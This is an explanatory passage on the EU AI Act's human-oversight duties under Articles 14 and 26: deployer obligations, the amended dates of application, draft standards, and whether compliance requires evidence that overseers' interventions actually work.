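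The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

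*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but this does not adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review per hour. Volvo's test-track experiments also suggest that awareness may not achieve much.

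None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set new dates.

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that fall under the product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some products, the Commission can limit the requirements of Article 14 where product law already protects people at least as well.

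The amendment also weakened a more general European Union duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Under the new wording, companies must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The requirement in Article 26 for competent overseers did not change.

### Does compliance require proof that interventions work?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires anyone to test whether overseers' interventions work. They set no minimum detection rate and do not specify how much competence is "necessary".

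Providers must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with the part of the Act that contains Article 14. A regulator could argue that demonstrating effective oversight requires testing it on people. But a company could try to comply by documenting only a stop button, a manual and a training course, and the wording of the two articles does not clearly rule this out.

Technical standards may settle how oversight roles should be designed, because companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to comply. A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them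 into service. It may therefore help deployers less, though they hire the overseers and set their workload.

ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, which was close to publication in mid-2026, covers all types of organisation and the whole life of an AI system. It offers guidance, so following it would not by itself prove compliance with EU law. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 of the Act. The draft guidelines that the law firm Paul, Weiss described after the July amendment dealt instead with which systems count as high-risk and what companies must disclose.

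EU rules are more demanding for airport screeners, who must detect a minimum share of projected threats. A similar rule for overseers of AI systems would need enough seeded cases to score each person reliably, and regulators would have to decide how many misses are acceptable.
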